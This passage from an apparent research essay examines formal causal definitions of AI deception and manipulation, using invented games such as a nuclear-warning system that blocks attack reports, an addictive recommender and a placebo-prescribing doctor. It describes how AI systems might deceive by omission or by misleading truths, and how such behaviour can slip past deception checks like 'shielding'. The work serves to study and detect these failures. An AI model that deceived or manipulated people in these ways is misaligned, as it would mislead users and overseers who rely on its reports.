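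Ward and colleagues claim that this holds at every equilibrium when an attack is less likely than not, but it fails in another Nash equilibrium, where S denies the report and T's policy is never to launch, even if she sees that an attack is coming. This policy does not lower T's payoff because no report ever reaches her. But S now gets 1 whether it reveals or denies the report, so it has no incentive to influence, which requires one policy to be worse than another. The verdict therefore depends on what T would do with a report she never receives. Ward and colleagues were already considering refinements such as subgame perfection, which would exclude this equilibrium by requiring sensible choices even in situations that never arise.

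For the intention definition, the reference policy is to reveal the report. If T were certain to hold back even when an attack was coming, revealing the report would give S a payoff of 1, the same as denying it. S therefore intentionally causes T to hold back when an attack is coming. In those cases T acts as she would if she had seen that there was no attack, and she would have launched if she had seen the truth. By the behavioural test, she falsely believes that no attack is coming.

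S doesn't share this belief. It would do so only if it would reveal the report on learning of an attack, which is when it most wants to hide it. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T three times in ten. Yet S and T have the same information, and both would put the chance of an attack at 0.3. Under the test, T has a belief and S has none only because T's choice depends on whether an attack is coming and S's doesn't.

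### Whether ignorance is an excuse

Ward and colleagues say that a definition based on honesty would exclude this game, because S never observes the information it withholds. The intention definition doesn't exclude the game. Although it refers to S's beliefs, it requires only that S not hold the false belief, and an agent that doesn't know a fact can easily meet that condition.

Other definitions require more. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reports a definition of withholding information by Chiaki Sakama and others:

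$$\neg C_{ij}\neg p \;\wedge\; B_i \neg p \;\wedge\; I_i B_j p.$$

Here agent $i$ does not tell agent $j$ that $p$ is false, believes that $p$ is false, and intends $j$ to believe $p$. The rules for annotators in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, are similar. Under these rules, silence is concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact and the fact was material in a context where leaving it out would give the user a false understanding. By all three standards, an AI that hasn't read the report is innocent.

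That is too lenient if T relies on S for warnings. In an invented variant, the probability of an attack is 0.6, and T thinks that S forwards nine in ten reports of an attack and none of the others. In fact, S blocks every report unread. When nothing arrives, T puts the chance of an attack at

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4} \approx 0.13$$

and holds back, although she would have launched if she had drawn no conclusion from the silence. When an attack is coming, S has misled her about as effectively as if it had told her that there was none. It would be a poor defence that S hadn't read the report, and accepting it would also encourage systems to avoid finding things out.

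Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that silence may even be lying when others can interpret it as a communication. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts withholding information as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. By Ellin's standard, S deceives the commander who relies on it for warnings, but not the one who knows that it blocks everything. She learns nothing from the silence and correctly keeps her estimate of the chance of an attack at 0.3. Keeping her ignorant is a serious wrong in a nuclear command system, but a different wrong from deceiving her.

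A formal model can miss this difference because of how it represents the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a naive listener, who treats each stated fact as very likely true and doesn't change her beliefs when something is left out. She would still put the chance of an attack at 0.6 and would launch, so S's silence could never reassure her.

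### No line between act and omission

"Reveal" and "deny" are two values of one variable, and the graph doesn't represent either as inaction. Suppose that in one version of the command system, reports go to T unless S intercepts them, while in another they stay in an archive unless S sends them. The two versions can have the same graph, functions and payoffs. In that case, with the same reference policy, the intention and incentive definitions each give the same verdict on both versions. Yet many people would judge intercepting a report more harshly than leaving it in the archive, and Chisholm and Feehan, as Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish deception by commission from deception by omission.

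The tester can restore the distinction between intercepting the report and leaving it in the archive, because the definition of intention lets her choose the reference policy. If she compares S with a system that does nothing, intercepting the report is deception, because T would otherwise have seen it. Leaving it in the archive isn't, because S also does nothing. The reference policy is then as good as S's own without any outcome having to be guaranteed, so S intends nothing under the definition. However, this rule would also excuse a lookout who sees the enemy approaching and keeps quiet so that his garrison will be captured.

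*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar choice of baseline for harm. If the baseline is a person's initial state, any significant change counts as harmful, even when a news service has made her better informed. The paper also describes work that compares people with how they would have changed without a recommender system. Using this second baseline for silence would mean condemning the interception but still excusing the lookout, since without him nobody would have warned the garrison either.

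The lookout deceives the garrison because he has a duty to warn it, and that duty isn't in the graph. A tester therefore has to decide what S had a duty to tell T before she can run the test. This makes omission harder to test, which may be one reason researchers have neglected it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All of them tested whether models made things up, but only 18% tested omission.

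### Silence that deceives nobody

Using full disclosure as the reference policy, which might seem safest, would make a card player deceptive merely for not showing its cards. In an invented game, S has the better hand with probability 0.3. T can fold and get 0, or call, in which case she wins 1 from S if her hand is better and loses 1 to S if it isn't. While S's cards are face down, T does best to call, and S expects −0.4. If S showed its cards, T would call only when she was going to win, and S would expect −0.7. But if T were certain to call when S had the better hand, showing the cards would also give S −0.4, so S intends her to call in those cases. When she does, she acts as though she had seen that S's hand was worse, which S doesn't believe, so S counts as deceiving her.

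Professional confidentiality gives the same result. A supplier asks a solicitor whether her client can pay his bills. The solicitor replies that she never discusses clients, and the supplier gives the client credit. If the client is insolvent and the solicitor wanted him to get the credit, she counts as deceiving the supplier. The incentive definition also classifies both her and the card player as deceivers. It has no reference policy to adjust, because it always compares T's decision with the one T would make if T saw the truth.

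One possible repair is a weaker reference policy, in which S acts as it actually does but also admits that it is withholding something. When S is a card player, the opponent already knows this, so the admission changes nothing and S intends nothing. But if the commander, who relies on S for warnings, learned that S had blocked a report unread, she would again put the chance of an attack at 0.6 and launch, giving S −1 instead of 1. S therefore intends her to hold back, and deceives her when an attack is coming.

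| Case | Reference policy: disclose everything | Reference policy: admit withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Commander knows that S blocks all reports | Deception | Not deception |
| Commander relies on S for warnings | Deception | Deception |
| Card player keeps cards face down | Deception | Not deception |
| Solicitor openly refuses to discuss a client | Deception | Not deception |
| Doctor says nothing to a patient's employer | Deception | Deception |

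The last verdict is wrong. A doctor who meets her patient's employer at a party doesn't have to say that she is withholding something, because that would reveal part of the secret. But her silence counts as deception under the repaired definition if she wants the patient to keep his job and the employer would fire him on learning of his illness. A contributor to AskPhilosophers (2015), a site where philosophers answer questions from the public, writes that people aren't always entitled to know something, or even to be told that something has been left out. Another contributor, Michael Shenefelt, adds that fraud prosecutions are often based on lying by silence. The doctor and a fraudster differ in what they owe the other person.

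### The host who offered cake

The intention definition, as Sahbane and colleagues restate it, requires T to have a false belief but doesn't require S to have caused it. In an invented example, a host who hasn't seen the weather forecast wants a guest to visit, and offers her cake. She could also stay at home or walk in the park. The chance of rain is 0.2, but she assumes the day will be dry.

| Guest's choice | Worth to her if dry | Worth to her if it rains |
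|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 2 | 2 |
| Walk in the park | 3 | −1 |
| Visit without cake | 1 | −3 |
| Visit with cake | 4 | 0 |

She expects a dry day, so she visits if the host offers cake and otherwise goes to the park. He gains 10 from her visit and loses 1 by offering cake, so offering it gives him 9. Under the reference policy, he doesn't offer it and gets 0.

| Visit guaranteed | Host's utility without offering cake | At least 9? |
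|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | No |
| Only on dry days | 8 | No |
| Only on rainy days | 2 | No |
| On all days | 10 | Yes |

Only a guarantee for all days is enough, so the host intends the visit on rainy days too. When it rains, the guest acts as if she had seen that it would be dry. If she had seen that it would rain, she would have stayed at home. The host doesn't believe that it will be dry, because he would offer the cake whatever the forecast. All three conditions hold, so under the definition he deceives her one day in five. But he did nothing to make her expect a dry day. She would have got wet in the park anyway, and the cake leaves her better off by 1.

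The verdict also depends on the price of the cake. If it cost 3, the host would get 7 by offering it. A guarantee of visits on dry days alone would give him 8, so that would be enough. Under the minimality rule in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, he would then no longer intend the rainy visits. So under the definition, he deceives his guest if the cake is cheap but not if it is expensive.

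The incentive definition handles this case correctly, at least for a guest who knows the odds. She would expect 3.2 from visiting, 2.2 from the park and 2 from staying at home, so she would still come. If she could also see the weather, the cake would still draw her away from the park on dry days. The host's influence doesn't depend on hiding the weather, so he has no incentive to signal the weather and therefore none to deceive her about it.

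### Requiring the signaller to cause the belief

An obvious fix is to require that T would not have had the false belief under the reference policy. The host then no longer counts as deceiving his guest, because without cake she would have gone to the park, which also shows that she expects a dry day.

This result depends on the park. Without it, a guest offered no cake would stay at home in any weather. By the behavioural test, she would then have no belief until the offer improved, like the buyer who refuses the violin at the higher price. The cake would therefore count as creating her belief, even though she had expected a dry day all along.

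If the reference policy is to reveal the withheld report, the repair doesn't change the verdict on that case. T would have known about the attack under that policy, so S's denial causes her false belief. Chisholm and Feehan's account of sustaining a false belief gives the same verdicts on the commander and the guest, because it depends on whether the person would have lost the belief without the deceiver's act, which is true of the commander but not of the guest.

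Mahon's requirement that the deceiver bring about the evidence for the belief distinguishes these cases better. A host who offers cake provides no evidence about the weather. If an AI blocks every report, its silence is evidence of no attack for a commander who expects warnings, but not for one who knows the reports are blocked. To apply this requirement formally, we have to specify what T infers from each observation, including the absence of a message.

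Another option is to repair the comparison by changing only what S tells T and keeping S's other actions fixed. The host's reference policy is then to offer the cake and admit anything he is withholding about the weather. He knows nothing about the weather, so he already does this and counts as intending nothing. The seller who cut the price of a violin without knowing its origin is cleared for the same reason.

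Suppose the host has seen the forecast. If he admitted that he was hiding something, his guest would look it up and stay at home on rainy days, and he would get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 instead of 9. If she were guaranteed to visit on rainy days anyway, he would get 9 again, so he intends those visits and deceives her. This verdict seems right. The price of the cake no longer matters, because he pays it under both policies.

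However, this repair works only if the model separates S's message from S's action. In the attack game, the signaller's action is also its message. A weak signaller that retreats gains 1 for acting according to its type and also reveals its weakness, so a tester can't change the message while keeping the action fixed.

### True statements that mislead

The intention definition doesn't mention whether S's words are true, which is an advantage when S misleads T without saying anything false. Suppose a man wants his sister to stay another week, so he tells her about real plane crashes to keep her off her flight. Suppose also that one flight in 100,000 crashes on a safe airline and one in 100 on an unsafe one. She initially thinks the odds are a million to one against her airline being unsafe. Her brother then describes three of its flights, all of which crashed.

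If she treats her brother's three crash stories as reports on flights chosen at random, each one multiplies the odds that the airline is unsafe by 1,000. Together they turn odds of a million to one against into a thousand to one in favour, and she cancels. If she knew that he had searched for crashes, and that any airline of that size has had at least three, she would learn nothing from the stories. The airline is safe and her brother doesn't believe otherwise, so he deceives her by the intention definition. The incentive definition can't capture her mistake, because at an equilibrium she would know how he chose the stories.

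Shi and colleagues use the term pragmatic distortion for technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication, as the brother's stories do. Only three of their 50 benchmarks touch on it, and none makes it the main subject.

A speaker can deceive with a single true sentence. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. She also saw him leave, but she expects Bob to infer that he may still be there. The survey classes this as implicit deception, because the false claim isn't part of what her words literally mean. Fallis discusses half-truths using Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, under which speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires. Bob assumes Alice is following it. If she admitted she was leaving something out, he would ask what it was, so the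 weaker reference policy correctly condemns her answer. It also condemns the brother, whose stories would have no effect if he admitted he had picked only crashes.

Abdulhai and colleagues use two measures of deception that can also give different results for selective truths. One is based on the accuracy of a listener's beliefs and the other on her rewards. Suppose a house costs 100. It is worth 100 to a buyer, plus 20 if the kitchen is new and minus 60 if the walls are damp. She thinks the kitchen is new with probability 0.5 and the walls are damp with probability 0.2, so she values the house at 98 and wouldn't buy it. The estate agent truthfully tells her that the kitchen is new. If she infers nothing from his silence about the walls, she now values the house at 108 and buys it. Her beliefs are more accurate than before, but the walls are damp, so the house is worth only 60 to her and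 she loses 40.

The agent has made her beliefs more accurate, since she is now right about the kitchen and no more wrong than before about the walls. He has therefore helped her by the measure based on beliefs, but deceived her by the measure based on rewards. The second verdict is better if he knew about the damp. But the measure based on rewards still counts it as deception if he didn't know, even though she then took a reasonable gamble and lost.

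The hardest case involves a true statement that leaves out nothing relevant. In an example from Mahon's article, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim distrusts him and concludes, as Pavel intends, that he is going to Minsk. This is clearly deception, and it meets the traditional definition. But if the honest reference policy is to name the true destination, Pavel follows it exactly, so under the formal definition he intends nothing and deceives nobody. Requiring him to admit what he is withholding doesn't help, because he has told Trofim where he is going. To count Pavel as a deceiver, a tester would have to compare him with someone who gives Trofim an accurate belief, which would mean lying to Trofim.

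## The tutor and the recommender, and telling beneficial persuasion from manipulation

Pavel misleads Trofim by telling him the truth. People can also steer each other without causing any false belief, for example by making someone feel guilty. A definition of manipulation has to cover such cases but exclude teaching and good advice, which also change what people think and do.

Suppose a tutoring program gets a utility of 1 if its pupil passes a test on fractions and 0 if she fails. The pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, so she thinks ½ + ⅓ = ⅖. Exercises on fractions would correct her mistake, but exercises on long division would not. The tutor sets the exercises on fractions, and she passes. If it had set them but her belief had stayed as it would have been after long division, she would have failed and its utility would have been 0. The tutor therefore has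 an instrumental control incentive over her belief. A program that got a utility of 1 by convincing her that a worthless investment was safe would have the same incentive and the same graph, with arrows from its decision to her belief and from her belief to its utility.

Both programs also intend the beliefs they cause. If the pupil were certain to learn about fractions anyway, the tutor could set long division instead and get just as much reward. But the tutor causes a true belief, while the other program causes a false one. We can't use truth to tell good influence from bad, though, when the influence doesn't work through beliefs.

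### Two ways to keep a user watching

Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper on intention uses a recommender system as its running example. A user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender has inferred her taste from her past behaviour. It can show her comedy, drama or addictive content. She watches anything that is addictive or that matches her taste, and nothing else. The recommender gets 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't.

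| Policy | Comedy fan | Drama fan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the user's taste | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always show addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always show comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ward and colleagues call the policy of matching tastes helpful and the addictive policy manipulative. Both are optimal, so training the recommender on watch-time alone does not favor the helpful one.

They conclude that the addictive recommender intentionally causes the user to watch, since any other policy would do as well if she were certain to watch anyway. The same is true of the helpful recommender. If the reference policy is "always comedy", guaranteeing that drama fans will watch raises its utility from 0.5 to 1, the same as either optimal policy. Guaranteeing that comedy fans will watch doesn't raise it, because they already do. Both recommenders therefore intend drama fans to watch, but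 not comedy fans. With other reference policies the answer changes, but it is always the same for both recommenders.

| Reference policy | Its expected utility | What must be guaranteed | Whose watching the recommender intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | Drama fans watch | Drama fans' |
| Always drama | 0.5 | Comedy fans watch | Comedy fans' |
| Always the genre the user dislikes | 0 | Everybody watches | Everybody's |
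| The other optimal policy | 1 | Nothing | Nobody's |

The last row is awkward for an auditor, who would naturally judge an addictive recommender by comparing it with a helpful one. In that comparison, the addictive recommender counts as intending nothing, because the helpful policy is already just as good. The definition of deception missed the bluffer in a mixed equilibrium for the same reason.

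It helps to add a variable to the graph for craving, which addictive content produces and which makes the user watch whatever comes on. With "always comedy" as the reference policy, the addictive recommender intends drama fans to feel the craving, because a drama fan who was certain to feel it would watch comedies too. The helpful recommender never produces craving, so it can't intend it.

However, the modeller has to think of craving before running the test, and the mathematics does not show that craving is a worse reason to watch than enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues also warn that an AI system may not separate a person's beliefs from her preferences as a human modeller would, so the variables in the graph may not match anything in the system's own planning.

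### What incentive and intent leave out

Carroll and colleagues discuss four elements that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They examine what goes wrong when a definition includes or omits each element, but don't combine the four into a single definition.

In their terms, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. The tutor example shows that an incentive to change people isn't enough for manipulation. Nor is it necessary, since a language model trained on novels might imitate a manipulative character even though its objective doesn't reward any effect on the reader. Incentives are still useful for developers to examine, because Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. The planning horizon also matters, because no recommender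 can get a user addicted in one step, but one that optimises over many steps could do it gradually.

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents, such as a recommender showing somebody addictive content once while trying options at random early in training. The content could harm the user without her realising it, and the objective would reward it, but the recommender would not be following any systematic plan. Carroll and colleagues also mention a weaker standard from Baron, under which a human manipulator need only aim at something and be reckless about how she gets it. The addictive recommender probably meets this standard. The helpful one might too, if it would have shown addictive content just as readily.

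Some researchers avoid separating good influence from bad by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that this influence is often what makes the system useful. Their example is a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn more, which would be worthless if it didn't try to change what students believe. Under the broad definition, GPT-4 would also be manipulating a patient with a suspected heart attack by urging them to seek help. The definition might help regulators decide which systems to inspect, but it is too broad to use as a rule for banning them.

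### Influence in plain sight

Carroll and colleagues call influence covert to the extent that a person doesn't know how a system is trying to change her. They think manipulation probably has to be covert. Influence she knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't.

Guilt trips don't fit this scheme. Suppose a user wants to log off from a companion app, and the app tells her how lonely it will be without her. She knows what it is doing, resents it, and stays for another hour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, cite guilt trips as a reason not to tie manipulation too closely to covertness, although they accept that covertness is a good proxy for it. The guilt trip doesn't seem to be coercion either. Carroll and colleagues report Wood's definition of coercion, under which the coercer leaves the victim only one acceptable choice.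 The user can log off at any time, though she would feel bad.

Covertness also doesn't distinguish the two recommenders. A typical user doesn't know how either of them chooses what to show her, and a pupil rarely knows how a program picked her next exercise. Even if a developer fully explained all three systems, the user of the addictive recommender might understand her craving and still have it. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that chatbots can harm people who know they are talking to a machine, and reports growing evidence that labels identifying a system as AI can deepen users' trust in it.

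Covertness is also hard to measure. A researcher can ask people whether they noticed a system trying to change their behaviour, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the question itself may prompt them to answer yes. Both people and the system's designers can also be wrong about how it works.

### A list of manipulative methods

A functional definition that doesn't require covertness comes from Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*. On their account, a language agent's communication is manipulative if

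1. a person registers something from the agent, and
2. she responds in a way that benefits the agent, because
   - the communication has bypassed her rational deliberation,
   - she has adopted a faulty mental state, or
   - she is under pressure, since the agent will impose a cost on her if she doesn't do what it says.

The definition doesn't require intent. Kenton and colleagues include the benefit to the agent so that the definition covers manipulation that the agent's objective rewards and excludes mistakes.

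This classifies both recommenders correctly, if we accept that craving bypasses deliberation and enjoyment doesn't. It also counts the open guilt trip as manipulation, whether we describe the user's guilt as a faulty mental state or as a penalty. The tutor doesn't count as manipulative, because the exercises make the pupil think. But if it locked her favourite game until she finished them, it would count as manipulative because it would be putting her under pressure, although many parents do the same.

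Kenton and colleagues acknowledge other false positives. Graphic images of the dangers of smoking arguably bypass deliberation, since they work by causing disgust or fear. Stories play on emotions, and some jokes work by making the listener briefly believe something false. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some entertainment might not count if the agent makes clear that it is entertaining. Otherwise they accept the broad definition for the sake of security, because they would rather know about these behaviours even when the behaviours benefit people.

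A more serious difficulty is that "bypassing rational deliberation" has no agreed meaning, as Kenton and colleagues also note. To put the condition into a causal graph, a modeller would have to specify how the person would have responded if she had deliberated. An example in Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper offers a starting point, although they use it only to illustrate interventions. They imagine a user who isn't tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches her taste. For this user, the helpful policy still earns 1, but the addictive policy earns 0. A tester could therefore call a policy manipulative to the extent that its success depends on the temptation.

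### Harm compared with what?

Some influence that bypasses deliberation seems to do good. When a government enrols people as organ donors unless they object, many more people are registered, because opting out takes effort. Carroll and colleagues say such a default is arguably a beneficial manipulation, but that one could still call it harmful because it overrides people's autonomy or rational deliberation.

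These views differ on what counts as harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "process harm" for harm that lies in how a system persuades someone. The paper holds that deception always involves a high level of process harm because it circumvents a person's rational decision-making. Under this approach, a system can wrong someone even while improving her life, which is impossible if only the outcome matters.

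The European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the EU's AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues quote, required both kinds of harm. To fall under the ban, a manipulative technique had to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Organ donation by default would probably escape the ban. So would the addictive recommender, unless somebody could show that the extra watching did significant harm. Krook worries about harm that a chatbot does over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. Such harm would be hard to prove.

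A regulator who wants to measure the outcome must also decide what to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues say "no recommender" could mean showing posts at random, showing the newest first, using a competitor's system, or not using a platform at all. Suppose a user would rate her life at 5 out of 10 with the recommender, 6 without any platform, 4 with the newest posts first, and 3 with the competitor's system. The recommender has harmed her compared with using no platform, but helped her compared with seeing the newest posts first or using the competitor's system. Carroll and colleagues add that the choice of baseline can involve a hidden political judgement, since people's opinions might have become more polarised without the system.

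### What people agree to, or would agree to

One can ask people what they want instead of defining harm. A user might ask a recommender to get her to study more mathematics, and Carroll and colleagues think such a request can be meaningful consent. They suggest that a platform could also ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of any changes in themselves.

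A system can easily win approval after the event by changing what people want. Suppose the recommender gradually turns drama fans into comedy fans. It can then show everyone comedy and earn 1 instead of 0.5, and the former drama fans will say they are happy with their new taste. Asking for approval beforehand, however, can block beneficial persuasion. The pupil who adds fractions wrongly sees no need for exercises on fractions, so the tutor might never get permission to correct her.

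Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, replaces a person's actual approval with hypothetical approval. On this account, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which are better than their actual ones but not perfect. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney proposes these definitions as part of a stricter standard for AI-generated content than we ordinarily apply to humans.

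Tarsney's definitions concern statements, but we can extend them to recommendations and defaults. The tutor passes, because with better information the pupil would endorse the correct rule for adding fractions. The graphic warning also passes if the smoker would want to quit on reflection. For organ donation, the answer differs from person to person, so no default fits everyone. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 would choose to donate after careful thought and 40 would not, and that nobody opts out of the default. Enrolling everybody would go against the considered choice of 40 people, and enrolling nobody would go against that of 60. A government can still choose the default that fits more people.

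Each system in the following table has learned to obtain the response in question because it is rewarded for doing so. The covertness column shows the result of counting any covert influence as manipulation.

| Case | All intentional influence | Covert influence | Kenton and colleagues | Tarsney's test, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor corrects a mistake | Manipulation | Depends on what the pupil knows | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
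| Recommender matches tastes | Manipulation | Depends on what the user knows | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Recommender shows addictive content | Manipulation | Depends on what the user knows | Manipulation | Manipulation if she would rather not watch |
| App openly guilt-trips a user into staying | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation if she would rather leave |
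| Graphic warning puts off a smoker | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation if she would want to quit |
| Default enrols organ donors | Manipulation | Depends on whether people notice | Manipulation | Depends on the person |

Tarsney's test matches ordinary judgement best in these cases, but it depends only on the result of the influence. If the companion app used the same guilt trip to make its user visit her sick father, and she would endorse the visit on reflection, the guilt trip would not count as manipulative under the test. Many people would still object to the method. If manipulation required both a bad method, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, and a result the person wouldn't endorse, the health warning would not count as manipulation and the addictive recommender still would. But then no method would count as manipulation if a system used it for the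 person's own good.

The test also requires someone to predict what people would endorse. This is easy for the sum of two fractions, but in a political dispute, each side is likely to think that better-informed people would agree with it. A developer who builds the test into a system therefore has to take a position on questions that its users dispute.

### The benevolent lie

In their 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to make lying for someone's own good pointless. Suppose that S can affect T's utility only by changing T's decision. Let $\pi^S_H$ be a policy that truthfully signals $V$, let $\pi^S$ be any other policy for S, and let T play a best response in each case, written $\pi^T_*$ and $\pi^{T\prime}_*$. Then

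$$\mathbb{E}_{(\pi^S_H,\, \pi^T_*)}\big[U^T\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(\pi^S,\, \pi^{T\prime}_*)}\big[U^T\big].$$

The proof starts from the fact that seeing $V$ can't make T worse off, because she could always ignore it and act as before. Under a truthful policy she already acts as though she had seen $V$, so she gets the full benefit of that information.

Ward and colleagues state the theorem's premise in terms of conditional probability: once we know T's decision, S's decision gives no further information about T's utility. Read literally, this can fail in their own shutdown game. If an honest system helps only when it is aligned, and the human always leaves it running, its behaviour still predicts her payoff because both depend on whether it is aligned. The premise has to be causal, so that every path of arrows in the graph from S's decision to T's utility must pass through T's decision.

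The theorem also needs $V$ to include everything useful that S could tell T. Suppose a patient needs to know both the right dose of a drug and whether she is allergic to it. A doctor who is truthful about the dose but keeps quiet about the allergy may leave her worse off than one who is vague about the dose but warns her about the allergy.

The causal premise fails for a placebo. In an invented example, a pill is a real painkiller with probability 0.8 and a dummy with probability 0.2, and only the doctor knows which. The real drug gives relief worth 5. The dummy gives relief worth 3 if the doctor calls it a painkiller, and none if she says it is a dummy. The inconvenience of taking either pill subtracts 1 from the patient's benefit.

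| Doctor's policy | Patient's utility with the drug | Patient's utility with the dummy | Patient expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "painkiller" | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Tell the truth | 4 | 0, because she refuses it | 3.2 |

The patient does better when the doctor lies. The doctor's words persuade her to take the dummy pill and also make it work. The second effect bypasses her decision, so the theorem doesn't apply. In a more realistic model, the relief might also disappear if she read the label herself. That would break another of the theorem's premises, that seeing $V$ doesn't change T's utility unless she acts differently.

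This is a lie, even if a kind one, and neither formal definition of deception handles it well. The incentive definition has us let the patient see what the pill is while leaving her payoffs unchanged. Even when she can see that it is a dummy, she still gets relief worth 3 if the doctor calls it a painkiller, so she still takes it. The doctor can still influence her, and so under this definition has no incentive to signal or deceive.

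To test the intention definition, suppose the doctor cares only about the patient's utility, so lying is worth 3.6 to the doctor and honesty 3.2. If the patient were certain to take the dummy even after being told what it was, taking it would lower her utility by 1 and bring no relief, so honesty would be worth only 3.0. Because guaranteeing the patient's decision doesn't make honesty as good as lying, the doctor doesn't intend that decision under the definition, which therefore fails to count the lie as deception.

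As with the recommender, the result changes if we add a mental variable, here the patient's expectation of relief, on which the dummy's effect depends. Guaranteeing the expectation alone leaves the value of honesty at 3.2, because she still refuses a pill that the doctor calls a dummy. But if she were certain both to expect relief and to take the pill, the value of honesty would be 3.6. The doctor then intends both the expectation and the decision. The patient acts as though she had seen the real drug, and the doctor doesn't believe that it is the real drug, so by this definition the doctor deceives her whenever the pill is a dummy.

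Kenton and colleagues deliberately count white lies as deception. They would rather know whether an AI's statements are true, even when a false one would help the listener, and they think it should usually be possible to help her without deceiving her. The doctor's statement is also deceptive under Tarsney's test, since with better information the patient would not endorse the belief that the pill contains a drug. It is less clear whether the statement is manipulative. A fully informed patient wouldn't take the dummy pill, because it wouldn't work on her, but she might well approve of her uninformed self taking it.

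### Cutting off influence, or checking for deception

Sahbane and colleagues' program checks each new policy for deception during training, a method they call shielding. They compared it with a blunter method, path-specific objectives, which removes unwanted routes of influence from the graph, in this case the arrow from S's decision to T's. They trained S on two games, keeping T's policy fixed throughout.

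One was the attack game, in which a weak S gains by posing as strong. With the arrow deleted, S could no longer gain by discouraging an attack, so its only incentive was the small reward for acting according to its type. A weak S earns that reward by retreating, so S learned to be honest.

They designed the other game so that S could earn something only by influencing T. A number $X$ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and a second variable $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. S sees both and reports a number. T sees only the report and bets on the value of $X$. S gains when T bets correctly, but when $Y = 1$, S can gain more if T instead bets on the number after $X$ (0 follows 2).

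Sahbane and colleagues don't state the payoffs, so suppose S gets 1 for a correct bet and 2 for the profitable wrong one. An honest S always gets 1. An S that reports the next number whenever $Y = 1$ gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 on average. T still does best to follow the report, which is right nine times out of ten, while a guess would be right only a third of the time. S intends the wrong bets, because if T were certain to make them anyway, honesty would also be worth 1.1. In those cases T has a false belief about $X$ that S doesn't share, so S deceives T one time in ten.

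With the arrow deleted, nothing S reports affects its own reward. Every policy is then equally good, and S has no reason to learn to tell the truth. If it ended up always reporting 0, T would be right a third of the time, and S would get 0.4 on average with these payoffs.

| Training method | Attack game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Optimal but deceptive | Optimal but deceptive |
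| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Shielding did at least as well in both games, but two single-round games are weak evidence for a general method. Sahbane and colleagues say both games are simple enough to solve without training. They also note that shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and that nobody knows how reliably it finds good safe policies.

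Whether path-specific objectives succeed in the attack game also depends on which action earns the small reward. If a weak S earned it for defending instead of retreating, deleting the arrow would lead S to defend every time, and T would learn nothing from watching it. Shielding wouldn't prevent this either, because S would prefer to defend even if T were certain to hold back. S therefore wouldn't intend T's decision, and the check would find no deception. Since each policy that passes becomes the reference for later comparisons, the program would from then on treat always defending as the honest standard.

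The check also tests one proposition at a time. In the betting game, S could lie only when $X = 2$ and $Y = 1$, by reporting 0. A check for false beliefs that $X = 1$ would miss this lie, because T would never wrongly believe that $X = 1$. So the tester has to list every proposition that S might lie about.

Neither method solves the recommender's problem when applied this way. The addictive policy would pass a check for deception, because the user needn't believe anything false. Deleting the arrow from the recommendation to her watching would leave the recommender with nothing to learn, as in the betting game. If the graph includes craving, however, a developer can cut the path through craving and leave the path through enjoyment. During training, the recommender would then get 1 for matching tastes, 0.5 for always showing comedy and 0 for addictive content, as it would with a user who wasn't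 tempted by addictive content.

Carroll and colleagues describe related work by Farquhar and others, in which the designer names a "delicate state", the parts of a person that the system should have no incentive to change, such as her beliefs or moods. For the recommender, the delicate state could be craving. The tutor's delicate state can't be the pupil's beliefs in general, because the tutor earns its reward only by changing what she believes. A developer would have to distinguish between ways of changing her beliefs, for example by letting the tutor gain from worked examples but not from flattery.

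## The agent that avoids finding out, and self-deception

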